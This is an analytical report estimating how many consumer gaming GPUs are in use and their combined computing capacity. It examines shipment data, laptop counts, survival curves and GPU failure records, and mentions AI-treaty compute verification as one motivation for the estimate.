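# Estimating the Number and Computing Capacity of Consumer Gaming GPUs

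## What is being counted, and the formula behind every estimate

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, and people have since used them for scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and artificial intelligence (AI). A gaming GPU is one sold to consumers mainly for games, either on a card for a desktop computer or inside a laptop. Makers ship tens of millions of them a year. This report estimates how many are in working computers today and how much computing they could do if they all ran at once.

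Nobody publishes the number of consumer gaming GPUs in use or their total computing capacity. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research comes closest. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, reports that 11.2 million desktop cards shipped that quarter. The firm's figure for the number in use is available only in a $3,000 report and excludes laptops.

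Game developers need the count to judge how demanding a game can be before too few people can run it, and market analysts use it to forecast how many owners will buy a replacement. A newer group of researchers studies how much of the world's computing power lies outside known data centers, where inspectors enforcing an AI treaty might miss it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls the inspectors' goal completeness, or accounting for every GPU that could train a model. Gaming cards make that goal harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 of Nvidia's H100, a data center chip of the same period. To verify how tens of AI chips are used, inspectors would therefore also have to check that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards.

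Whether anyone could train a large model that way is a separate question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no basic obstacle to linking many gaming GPUs, but judged massively decentralized training infeasible at the time. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, concluded that training over the internet at the largest scale is probably feasible, and that the number of chips organizers can gather is a tighter limit than the engineering.

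### The boundary of a gaming GPU

The count includes desktop graphics cards and discrete laptop GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. It excludes integrated GPUs, game consoles, workstation cards and data center accelerators. One of these choices changes the total by more than a factor of ten, though some barely affect it.

An integrated GPU sits inside the computer's main processor and shares the slower system memory, as Jon Peddie Research's *Add-in Board Market Decreased in Q2; AMD Lost Market Share* (2015) explains. Ordinary office computers rely on one. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, reports 72.8 million PC GPUs for the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the number of desktop cards. That is 118 GPUs for every 100 main processors, because a gaming laptop usually has both an integrated and a discrete GPU and is counted twice.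 The gap is wider in forecasts of the number in use. For 2029, Peddie forecasts 3 billion GPUs of all kinds in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, and 183 million add-in boards, the industry's name for cards that plug into a desktop computer, in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*. A figure in the billions for GPUs in use almost certainly includes integrated graphics.

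Counting laptops shifts the estimate the other way, because the most quoted shipment reports omit them. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that makers sold about 20 million discrete GPUs for consumer PCs in the second quarter of 2026. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* counts 12.5 million add-in boards for the same quarter. The difference of 7.5 million is a rough figure for laptops, because it subtracts one firm's count from a news outlet's inference. If it is about right, adding laptops raises the quarter's count by 60%, but raises computing power by less, because a laptop GPU usually runs slower than the desktop card of the same name.

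Workstation cards use similar chips to gaming cards but are sold to engineers, designers and film studios. They are hard to remove from the count because the board reports combine them with gaming cards. CGW's *Graphics Add-In Board Market Shows Double-Digit Growth Year to Year*, a trade-press summary of Jon Peddie Research's figures for late 2021, lists workstations, servers, rendering farms, mining farms and scientific instruments among the machines that use add-in boards. The firm tracks workstations in a separate series, which it sells for $9,500. Herrera's public article, *The workstation market softens in Q2’26*, gives only percentage changes, such as a 2.3% fall in shipments over the year. Anyone without the paid series has to guess how many workstation cards to subtract.

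Whether to count consoles is a matter of convention. Display Daily's *The Balance of Power in Gaming 2018 V4* (2018) covered both PCs and consoles and gave a total for "gaming GPUs", so two totals with that label can differ by the number of PlayStations and Xboxes in use. One reason to exclude consoles is that a modern console's graphics processor shares a chip with its main processor. Another is that owners cannot normally run other people's programs on a console, which matters to anyone asking what the hardware could do besides play games.

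Data center accelerators, the chips that companies buy for AI work in servers, are the easiest to separate. Jon Peddie Research excludes them from its PC total and puts them at 3.75 million for the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of AI chip sales leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs, though it notes that some AI practitioners use them. GPUs are therefore classified by product, regardless of use. The count of gaming GPUs includes gaming cards in mining farms and small AI laboratories, so it is somewhat larger than the number of cards that people play games on.

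### Speed and amount of work

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures computing speed. The usual prefixes are tera (10<sup>12</sup>), peta (10<sup>15</sup>) and exa (10<sup>18</sup>). *FusionAI* (2023), a proposal for training language models on consumer hardware, lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card at 82.58 teraFLOP/s, or about 83 trillion operations a second.

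FLOP without the "per second" is an amount of work, equal to speed multiplied by time. The amount and the speed are easy to mix up in print. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), a paper on volunteer computing software, distinguishes them only by capitalization, using FLOPs for the amount and FLOPS for the speed. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at that speed, it would complete about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which Epoch AI compares to the work that went into training GPT-4.

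Rules on AI use both speeds and amounts of computation. The draft treaty that Parshall analyzes would exempt clusters below 15,824 teraFLOP/s from registration, which is the speed of sixteen H100s at 989 teraFLOP/s each. Parshall worries about a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is an amount. One cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would need about 2,000 years to complete it. Finishing within two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s. The capacity of the world's gaming GPUs is a speed, so comparing it with a training run requires choosing a length of time.

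### Shipped, in use, switched on, available to others

"How many gaming GPUs are there?" can mean four different things, and published claims often slide from one to another.

Cards ever shipped is the sum of all deliveries from makers into the sales channel. It can only grow, because it still includes cards that broke or went into a drawer years ago. It also includes some that no user has bought yet. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) notes that the 11.82 million cards shipped in early 2026 were not necessarily sold.

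The installed base, or cards in use, is the number of cards in working computers on a given date. An estimate of total capacity normally requires this number, but it is the hardest quantity to observe because no one reports when a card is retired.

Even fewer cards are switched on at any given moment. In early 2026 Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, put the computing power of players of its game Fortnite at up to 30 gigawatts. Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* points out that this counts all players, whether or not they are online at the same time. The figure also combines PCs with consoles, and a gigawatt measures electrical power, so converting it to FLOP/s requires further assumptions.

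Last come the cards whose owners would lend them to somebody else's project. Anderson works down to this quantity from the top, for all consumer computers and not only those with gaming cards. More than 2 billion desktops and laptops, at a peak of 3 teraFLOP/s each, make 6,000 exaFLOP/s. Desktop machines are available for volunteer work about 60% of the time, and between 5% and 10% of the people who learn about volunteer computing take part. Multiplying through leaves 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s. (Anderson also considers phones, and arrives at "hundreds".)

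Volunteers were actually lending 93 petaFLOP/s at the time, from about 700,000 devices with 560,000 GPUs between them. That is about one part in 65,000 of the peak, and well under a thousandth of the calculated potential. Two of the calculation's assumptions are weak. The participation rate applies to people who have heard of volunteer computing, and most owners have not. The calculation also assumes 3 teraFLOP/s per device, but each lent device delivered on average about 0.13 teraFLOP/s, or 4% of that. A large installed base is therefore poor evidence of a large usable network, and estimating the size of the usable network requires evidence about owners as well as chips.

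### The master formula

Estimates of total capacity multiply the same few things together. For each model of card and each year in which it shipped, take the number of units, keep the fraction still in use, and multiply by the speed of one card. Then add up the results:

C = Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> N(m, y) × S(t − y) × F(m)

Here C is the capacity in FLOP/s at date t, N(m, y) is the number of cards of model m shipped in year y, S is the fraction of cards still in use at a given age, and F(m) is the speed of one card of model m. Without F(m), the sum gives the number of cards in use.

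The three factors come from different sources and are not equally reliable. Shipments come from market research, mainly the quarterly reports of Jon Peddie Research, with an amount added for laptops. Survival is based mostly on assumptions about how long people keep a card. Speed comes from the maker's specification sheet, which is exact but lists several speeds for the same chip.

One piece is missing: the public shipment reports break the total down by maker and not by model. The usual substitute is the Steam hardware survey, in which Valve, the owner of the largest PC game store, asks users each month to share what their computers contain. That survey describes cards in use, so its percentages belong after the survival step. In practice the estimator finds the total number in use first, and then multiplies it by an average speed:

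C = n × Σ<sub>m</sub> p(m) × F(m)

where n is the number of cards in use and p(m) is model m's share of them. With perfect data the two versions agree.

A third version of the formula uses spending instead of unit counts. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) multiplied each year's spending on GPUs by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year, and then by the fraction of chips surviving. The spending figures came from consulting firms whose full reports are behind a paywall, but a sample of one report suggested that they included integrated GPUs, such as those in Apple devices. The result is a total for GPUs of every kind, and the gaming cards can't be separated out. The method also still depends on survival rates, and AI Impacts called its own figures for these "highly speculative".

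### A toy example

Suppose Nvidia's RTX 3080 and RTX 4080 were the only gaming cards ever made, and both shipped only in 2022 and 2023. The speeds below come from *FusionAI*, but the shipments and survival fractions are invented.

| Model | Year shipped | Units shipped | Still in use | Cards in use | Speed per card (teraFLOP/s) | Capacity (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 2022 | 3.0 million | 80% | 2.4 million | 29.77 | 71.4 |
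| RTX 3080 | 2023 | 1.0 million | 90% | 0.9 million | 29.77 | 26.8 |
| RTX 4080 | 2022 | 0.5 million | 80% | 0.4 million | 48.74 | 19.5 |
| RTX 4080 | 2023 | 2.0 million | 90% | 1.8 million | 48.74 | 87.7 |
| Total | | 6.5 million | | 5.5 million | | 205.5 |

The survey method gives the same total. Of the 5.5 million cards in use, 60% are RTX 3080s and 40% are RTX 4080s, so the average speed is 0.6 × 29.77 + 0.4 × 48.74 = 37.36 teraFLOP/s. Multiplying by 5.5 million cards gives 205.5 exaFLOP/s.

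Anderson's rates convert the number of cards in use into the number on loan. With 60% of the machines available at a given moment, 3.3 million cards remain. If 5% to 10% of owners take part, the network has 165,000 to 330,000 cards and a peak of 6 to 12 exaFLOP/s.

In the example, if only 60% of the 2022 cards survive instead of the assumed 80%, the number in use drops by 13%, to 4.8 million, and capacity drops by 11%, to 183 exaFLOP/s. Capacity drops less because the older cards are mostly the slower model.

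Choosing a different speed changes the total far more. *FusionAI* lists a second speed for both cards, about twice the first, and using it would about double the total. The choice of speed also affects comparisons with data center chips. Dividing the RTX 4090's 82.58 teraFLOP/s by the H100's 989 makes the gaming card worth a twelfth of an H100, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts a high-end gaming card as a third of one. The H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, which only multiply matrices, while the RTX 4090 figure is for its general-purpose cores.

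## Counting the cards sold

The master formula starts with N, the number of cards makers shipped each year. AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which design the chips, do not publish how many gaming GPUs they sell, so the public numbers are estimates by market research firms. Nearly all of these estimates come from Jon Peddie Research (JPR), which has tracked add-in boards every quarter since 1987, according to GraphicSpeak's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021*.

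### How analysts count

An analyst could count cards at several points on their way to the buyer. In 2019, two companies supplied the GPUs, 54 companies sold boards built around them, and about a dozen PC makers offered computers with a board inside, according to a JPR release on the hardware news site TechPowerUp. Intel became the third GPU supplier in 2022. Counting chips requires data from the fewest companies, but a chip leaves the factory well before anyone uses it for gaming. Retail sales happen closer to the time of use, but counting them misses the boards inside complete PCs. JPR reports shipments, and Computer Graphics World's *Q3 2016 Add-in Board Shipments* (2016) describes these figures as estimates. The firm's free releases give results without a method, so outsiders can mostly check the numbers only against each other.

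Mercury Research also sells estimates of processor and graphics chip shipments. IDC counts complete PCs, so anyone starting from its figures has to guess what fraction contain a discrete GPU. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* takes its board count from JPR and cites IDC only on the outlook for PC sales. The technology press typically relies on JPR in this way, so articles that give the same number are usually repeating a single estimate.

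JPR publishes the total number of boards, the number of desktop processors and the change in each chip company's market share for free. The paid board report adds each supplier's share of units, and JPR's $3,000 report on PC GPUs of all kinds includes a workbook with the data behind its charts. Reporters estimate some of the missing figures by multiplying market shares by total shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* puts AMD's shipments at 0.57 million cards in the fourth quarter of 2025, which is 5% of 11.48 million boards. If that share was rounded to the nearest percent, AMD could have shipped anywhere from 0.52 to 0.63 million cards.

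### Boards shipped each year

Annual totals are easy to find for most years since 2020. GraphicSpeak gives 42 million boards for 2020 and more than 50 million for 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low*, which also uses data from Jon Peddie Research (JPR), gives 49.15 million for 2021 and 37.86 million for 2022. Tom's Hardware's later article gives 34.7 million for 2024 and 44.28 million for 2025. JPR's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about the same total. Its *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) gives 9.2 million for the first quarter and 11.6 million for the second, and its figures for the third and fourth quarters are 12.02 million and 11.48 million.

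The 2023 total is just under 31 million boards. TechPowerUp reports 18.2 million for the first half of 2024, 46% more than a year earlier, which implies 12.5 million for the first half of 2023. Wccftech's *AMD Gained 17% While NVIDIA Gained 4.7% Discrete AIB GPU Shipments* gives 8.9 million and 9.5 million for the other two quarters.

Fewer sales figures are public for the years before 2020. AnandTech reported 32.65 million boards for the first three quarters of 2015 and 34.4 million for the same quarters of 2016. If the fourth quarter of each year matched the average of the other three, the totals were about 44 and 46 million. Tom's Hardware called 2022's 37.86 million the lowest annual total ever, so the totals for 2017, 2018 and 2019 were presumably higher. That remark is the only evidence for 2017 and 2018. For 2019, Tom's Hardware also wrote that AMD shipped around 10 million boards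 and that Nvidia shipped fewer than its 30.34 million of 2022, so the total was at most about 40 million.

| Year | Boards shipped (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 44 | Three quarters, scaled up to a year |
| 2016 | about 46 | Three quarters, scaled up to a year |
| 2017 | at least 38 | Lower limit only |
| 2018 | at least 38 | Lower limit only |
| 2019 | 38 to 40 | Limits from later articles |
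| 2020 | 42 | Annual total |
| 2021 | 49 to 50 | Two versions of the annual total |
| 2022 | 37.9 | Annual total |
| 2023 | about 31 | Two quarters plus a growth rate |
| 2024 | 34.7 | Annual total |
| 2025 | 44.3 | Annual total; JPR later used 44.8 |
| 2026, first three quarters | 35.5 | 11.8, 12.5 and 11.2 |

The 2016 figure of 46 million is a reasonable placeholder for 2017 and 2018. An error there would have little effect on a 2026 estimate, because those cards are now eight or nine years old. Most of the estimate comes from better documented years, since makers shipped about 274 million boards from the start of 2020 to September 2026.

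### Adding the laptops

To add the laptops missing from the board count, an estimator needs a unit total for discrete GPUs, which JPR does not publish, as Tom's Hardware notes. The free releases do contain enough to work one out. JPR publishes the number of PC GPUs of every kind, the number of integrated GPUs and the number of boards. What remains after subtracting the integrated GPUs and the boards should be discrete laptop GPUs:

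laptop GPUs = all PC GPUs − integrated GPUs − add-in boards

*Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially* (Peddie, 2026) gives the integrated count, and *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* (Peddie, 2026) gives the total for the second quarter of 2026. The total for 2025 in the table below is calculated from the 5.0% fall that Peddie reported for the following year.

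| Quarter | All PC GPUs (millions) | Integrated | Boards | Remainder: laptops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 76.6 | 57.1 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 75.5 | 56.6 | 12.5 | 6.4 |
| Q3 2026 | 72.8 | 54.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 |

The laptop figure is a small difference between large numbers, so a 1% error in JPR's count of integrated GPUs for the latest quarter would change it by 8%. Errors of that size are likely, since two JPR releases ten days apart put the quarter's PC processors at 60.8 million and about 61.4 million.

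The subtraction also cannot show whether laptop shipments are rising or falling from one quarter to the next. It gives a slight rise in the third quarter of 2026, but Peddie reported that discrete GPUs as a whole fell 8.4%, which would leave about 6.1 million for laptops, a decline. For the second quarter, the rougher figure of 7.5 million, based on the Tom's Hardware estimate, is about a sixth higher than the subtraction gives.

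All these versions fall between 6 and 7.5 million laptops a quarter, or roughly 50% to 60% of the number of boards. For 2025, that ratio adds 22 to 27 million laptops to the 44 million boards. Applying it to everything since 2020 brings the total to between 410 and 440 million gaming GPUs, but the ratio comes from three recent quarters and may have been different in 2020. JPR's report on PC processors and integrated GPUs, which costs $250, could help narrow the range. The remainder also includes laptops sold as workstations, which the free releases do not count separately.

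### Boards that are not in a gamer's computer

JPR's total includes some boards that consumers have not yet bought. Makers ship to a channel of distributors, shops and PC builders, whose stock can grow or shrink by millions of boards. In early 2019, TechPowerUp reported, Peddie said that the channel had been "burdened with too much inventory" in 2018 and expected the surplus to depress sales of discrete GPUs into the second quarter of 2019. Quarterly shipments fell by about half during 2022, from 13.4 million to 6.8 million, and Peddie again described excess stock at the end of that year.

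These swings mostly cancel in a total covering several years, because shops eventually sell nearly everything, but the total still includes boards unsold on the final date. If the channel holds one month of supply, the total at the end of September 2026 includes almost 4 million boards that nobody has used yet.

The count also includes workstation boards. JPR's release for the second quarter of 2025 mentions a new one among the products launched, alongside Nvidia's and AMD's gaming cards. The count excludes data center accelerators, but JPR gives their growth rate under the headline of its board release, so readers could mistake them for part of the total. Adding the 3.75 million accelerators from the latest quarter would inflate the number of boards by a third.

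Many of the remaining boards are too slow to interest most gamers. Shilov (2016), in *Discrete Desktop GPU Market Trends Q3 2016*, put sales of the most expensive class of cards at 5.9 million in 2015, a record at the time but only about one board in seven. Cheaper "mainstream" boards were losing sales to improved integrated graphics, but still sold in large numbers. Multiplying the number of boards sold in those years by the speed of a well-known gaming card would therefore greatly overestimate their computing power.

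Gaming cards that end up in servers cause the opposite problem to workstation boards, because they are sold as gaming cards but not used for gaming. A small AI company can fill a rack with cards from a shop, and JPR's total includes them like any others. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* infers from the small number of new desktop PCs that most boards in the second quarter of 2026 were for gamers buying at retail. The small number of new PCs suggests that most boards were sold at retail, but it doesn't show where buyers used them.

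JPR's free releases do not estimate how many cards went into servers. The nearest precedent is mining. In *The add-in board market decreased in Q4'17 from last quarter*, Dow counted over three million boards sold for mining in 2017. Server use affects total computing capacity only if cards in servers wear out at a different rate. For every 1% of boards sold in 2025 that went into servers, private owners would hold about 440,000 fewer.

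Other mistakes come from mislabeled numbers. GraphicSpeak reported that board shipments rose 29.5% "compared to last year," although its totals for 2020 and 2021 differ by only about 19%. TechSpot's *Graphics card shipments surpassed the 50 million mark last year* shows that the 29.5% compares one fourth quarter with another. In late 2025, TechSpot reported a JPR forecast that the discrete GPU market would reach 152 million units by 2029. JPR's figure was for boards in use, and a reader who took it for annual sales would expect sales to more than triple.

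### Checking a release by arithmetic

Most JPR releases contain enough numbers for readers to check one against another. The release for the second quarter of 2026 gives 12 million boards in the headline and 12.5 million in the text. It also reports 14 million desktop processors and an attach rate (boards per desktop processor) of 89%. That rate matches 12.5 million boards, whereas 12 million would give 86%. The next quarter's release confirms the higher figure, because it reports a 9.9% fall to 11.22 million, which implies 12.45 million in the second quarter.

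Jon Peddie Research's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased 4.4% from last quarter* has a similar mismatch, with 11 million boards in the headline and 11.5 million in the text. JPR's headlines apparently drop the decimals instead of rounding. Someone who used the figures from both headlines would undercount shipments by about a million boards in total.

Attach rates for quarters before 2026 need checking. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) gives a rate of 162% for the third quarter of 2025, but makers shipped 12.02 million boards and 19.2 million desktop processors that quarter, a ratio of 63%. The table shows the same discrepancy in Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024).

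| Quarter | Boards (millions) | Desktop processors (millions) | Ratio | Attach rate in the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 40% | 141% |
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 53% | 154% |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 63% | 162% |
| Q4 2025 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 55% | 55% |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 89% | 89% |

Through the third quarter of 2025, JPR added 100 percentage points to the ratio, possibly because the old rate also counted an integrated GPU in every processor. JPR then switched to the plain ratio, so the rate appeared to fall from 162% to 55% in three months, while shipments fell by less than 5%. Taken literally, 162% of 19.2 million processors would have meant 31 million boards in a single quarter.

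Growth rates can reveal revisions that JPR did not announce. JPR probably raised its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 by about 400,000 boards. The release that I-Connect007 reprinted gives 11.48 million for that quarter, but Peddie later described the 11.82 million boards of early 2026 as a 0.6% decrease from the previous quarter, which implies 11.89 million. With the higher number, the four quarters of 2025 add up to 44.7 million, close to the 44.8 million that Peddie used for the year in November 2026.

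Some conflicts have no such explanation. The release for the second quarter of 2026 gives growth as 10%, but a rise from 11.8 to 12.5 million is 6%, as Tom's Hardware also calculated. In November 2026, JPR first reported that boards had fallen 4% in the third quarter, and a week later that they had fallen 9.9%. The later figure is better because it comes with a unit count and is consistent with the reported fall of 6.6% from a year earlier.

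Typing errors are the easiest to catch. Peddie's *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by -1.3% from last quarter* gives shipments of 756 million GPUs and 66.8 million processors in one quarter, but the GPU figure should be 75.6 million. Tom's Hardware, in its article on 2022, reports that Nvidia shipped 13 million GPUs in a quarter when the whole industry shipped 7.3 million. Nvidia's 84% share of that total is 6.13 million, so the writer probably dropped the "6." The same article gives the drop from 13.19 million to 7.3 million as 27.4%, but it is 45%.

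### Units against money

Dividing revenue by units gives an average price, which readers can compare with actual card prices. Jon Peddie Research (JPR) valued the boards sold in the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion, or about $730 each. Tom's Hardware reported $24.14 billion for 2022, or about $640 a board, and $51.8 billion for 2021, the height of the cryptocurrency boom, or more than $1,050 a board. JPR's *Global Add-in Board Market Soars in Q4 2019* (2020) put that quarter's sales at $3.9 billion. Shipments had grown 12.2%, from 10.5 million to about 11.8 million, so the average price was about $330.

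All four averages are believable for a mix of cheap and expensive cards, whereas a misplaced decimal point would have produced $73 or $7,300. The check is less conclusive because JPR estimates both units and revenue. If it calculates revenue by multiplying units by typical prices, an error in the units carries over into the revenue and the average price still looks right. JPR's text for the second and third quarters of 2026 contains no dollar total, so the check can't be repeated for the latest data.

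Nvidia reports its gaming revenue every quarter, which provides a check on JPR's board count from outside JPR. Nvidia had 92% of the board market in the third quarter of 2025. If its cards sold at the average price, buyers spent about $8.1 billion on them. Nvidia's revenue from those cards should be well below that, because board makers and shops take part of the price. But its gaming revenue also includes laptop GPUs, and its financial quarters end about a month after the calendar ones. Because the errors run in both directions, the comparison would reveal a board count that was several times too high, but not one that was off by 20%.

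### The forecast for 2026 and the result so far

In the release for the fourth quarter of 2025, Peddie predicted that "the PC and AIB market will decline almost 10% in 2026," citing memory prices, tariffs and customers putting off replacements. A 10% decline would mean about 39.9 million boards that year.

Makers had shipped 35.5 million boards by the end of September, 8% more than in the same months of 2025. For the forecast to be right, they would have to ship only 4.3 million in the fourth quarter, far fewer than the 6.8 million they shipped during the slump in late 2022. If fourth-quarter shipments match those of the third, the year's total will be near 46.8 million, about 6% above 2025.

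Higher prices at first increased graphics board shipments, which Peddie had expected to fall. Buyers who feared further increases bought early, and shipments in the second quarter were the highest since the start of 2022. Shipments then began to fall in the third quarter, when they normally grow by 13.6%, according to *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026). The forecast has been more accurate for PCs as a whole, with processor shipments in the third quarter 6.5% lower than a year before.

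JPR's longer forecasts are no steadier. In December 2025 the firm expected board shipments to shrink by 0.7% a year. Its next three available forecasts, which covered slightly different periods, were for declines of 5.9%, 2.5% and 9.1% a year. An estimate for a past date needs no forecast, and one for the end of 2026 needs a guess only for the fourth quarter. The 2026 total would be about 42 million boards if that quarter were as weak as late 2022, and about 48 million if it were as strong as the second quarter of 2026.

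## Estimating how many of the cards sold are still in use

Estimating how many of the 274 million boards shipped since the start of 2020 are still in use requires S, the survival fraction in the master formula.

### How a card leaves the count

A card leaves the installed base when it fails or when its owner retires it, meaning they stop using it while it still works. A retired card might sit in a drawer or in an old computer that nobody turns on. Resold cards, including former mining cards bought by gamers, stay in the count because they only change computers.

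A card usually stays in use longer than its first owner keeps it, because of resale. Suppose a gamer buys a new card every three years and sells the old one to someone who uses it for another three. Each card is used for six years, but a survey of people who buy new cards would give a lifetime of three. Studies of how often people replace their PCs also miss second-hand use, and a desktop owner can change the card without replacing the PC. Age at disposal, taken from statistics on electronic waste, overstates a card's working life because the card can sit in a drawer for years before anyone throws it away.

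### Survival curves and the steady-state rule

A survival curve gives S at every age for a cohort, meaning the cards shipped in one year. One common choice assumes that lifetimes follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

S(a) = 1 − Φ((a − μ)/σ)

Here a is the card's age and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With a mean lifespan of 6 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, about 98% of cards are still in use after three years, 50% after six and 2% after nine.

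Engineers who study failures often use the Weibull curve instead:

S(a) = exp(−(a/λ)<sup>k</sup>)

The scale λ stretches the curve, and the shape k determines how the risk that a card leaves use changes with age. The risk is constant if k is 1 and rises with age if k is above 1. With k = 2 and the same mean of 6 years, 82% of cards remain after three years, 46% after six and 17% after nine. That wider spread is probably closer to the gaming market, where some people upgrade every generation and others keep a card for a decade.

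If shipments are steady, the details of the curve do not affect the total. Each year's N cards contribute N × S(a) at age a, and the area under the survival curve equals the mean lifetime L, so the number in use is

n = N × L

Board shipments averaged about 40 million a year from 2020 to 2025. If boards last six years on average, about 240 million are in use, and each extra year of average lifetime adds about 40 million.

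The rule fails when shipments grow quickly, because most units are too new to have been retired. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's data center chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, chips more than three years old contribute at most about a twelfth of the total. Raising the assumed mean lifetime from 3 years to 9 increased Epoch AI's estimate of the total only from about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Gaming shipments have been roughly flat, so tripling the assumed lifetime would roughly triple the estimated number of cards in use. The lifetime assumption may therefore need to be much more accurate for gaming cards than for data center chips.

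### The lifetimes that researchers assume

AI Impacts modeled GPU lifespans as a normal distribution with a mean of 6 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mean is a compromise between anecdotal claims in a web article that GPUs last 5 years under heavy use and 7 or more under moderate use. AI Impacts also calculated a low case with a mean of 3 years and a high case in which every GPU made since 2010 still existed.

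Epoch AI chose a mean lifetime of 5 years for data center chips and took the standard deviation from AI Impacts. The mean is the geometric midpoint of 2.9 years, from a study of the Titan supercomputer, and about 9 years, from failures that Meta logged while training its language model Llama 3.1. Both figures are mean times between failures, or total running time divided by the number of failures. These failures did not necessarily destroy the GPU, so Epoch AI treated both figures as lower limits on lifetime.

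The six-year figure suits a gaming estimate better because it refers partly to moderate use, but there is little evidence for it. The five-year figure is better documented but measures something else.

### What the server records measure

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation on Titan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran from 2012 to 2019. The machine held 18,688 GPUs at a time. AI Impacts took its low estimate of GPU lifespan, 3 years, from this study.

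Other descriptions of the same machine suggest much longer lives. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers two kinds of failure that often led to a GPU's replacement. Of the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, 4,220 failed in one of these ways. Only a few of the newer GPUs did. Dividing 100,000 years of operation by about 4,220 failures gives more than 20 years per failure, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 2.9.

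The three-year figure may reflect how long GPUs stayed in the machine. Titan's records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, which averaged a little over three years of service. That average is shorter than the average time a GPU would have lasted, because it includes GPUs that were still running when Titan shut down and thousands that operators evidently removed before either failure occurred.

Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, read the fraction surviving from the Titan study's curves. In the bottom third of each cabinet, where cold air entered, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the best-cooled GPUs and more than 60% of the worst-cooled were still working. If GPUs had failed at a constant rate of one per 2.9 years of operation, only about 36% would have been left after three years.

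Many of Titan's failures also had a cause that would not apply to most gaming cards. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research summary, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their circuit boards. Failures were more common among GPUs that ran hotter or worked more. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) therefore models both the room's layout and the network connections, since neighboring cabinets share warm air and connected GPUs often share jobs. A gaming card has no neighboring cabinets or connected GPUs, and if its owner plays for three hours a day, it runs for only an eighth as long as a GPU that never stops.

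The Llama 3.1 figure comes from a log of training interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7% of them, or about 246, to GPU problems. Epoch AI counted 268. Training used 16,384 H100s for a total of about 2,400 GPU-years, which works out to one failure per 10 GPU-years using Meta's count, or per 9 using Epoch AI's. However, an error that interrupts training does not necessarily mean the GPU has to be thrown away.

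A later training job shows how much the rate depends on the operators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in GPU memory, computing circuits and temperature control caused about 32% of them. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is one such interruption for every 30 years of GPU operation. Faulty computing circuits were once the leading cause, but fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific problems and quickly isolated malfunctioning GPUs. In another category of interruption, seven faulty servers caused 37 interruptions, so there can be several times as many interruptions as broken machines.

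Results from server studies also differ on which parts fail. Memory was the leading cause of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, found memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. If results differ this much between server systems, they are a weak guide to gaming PCs.

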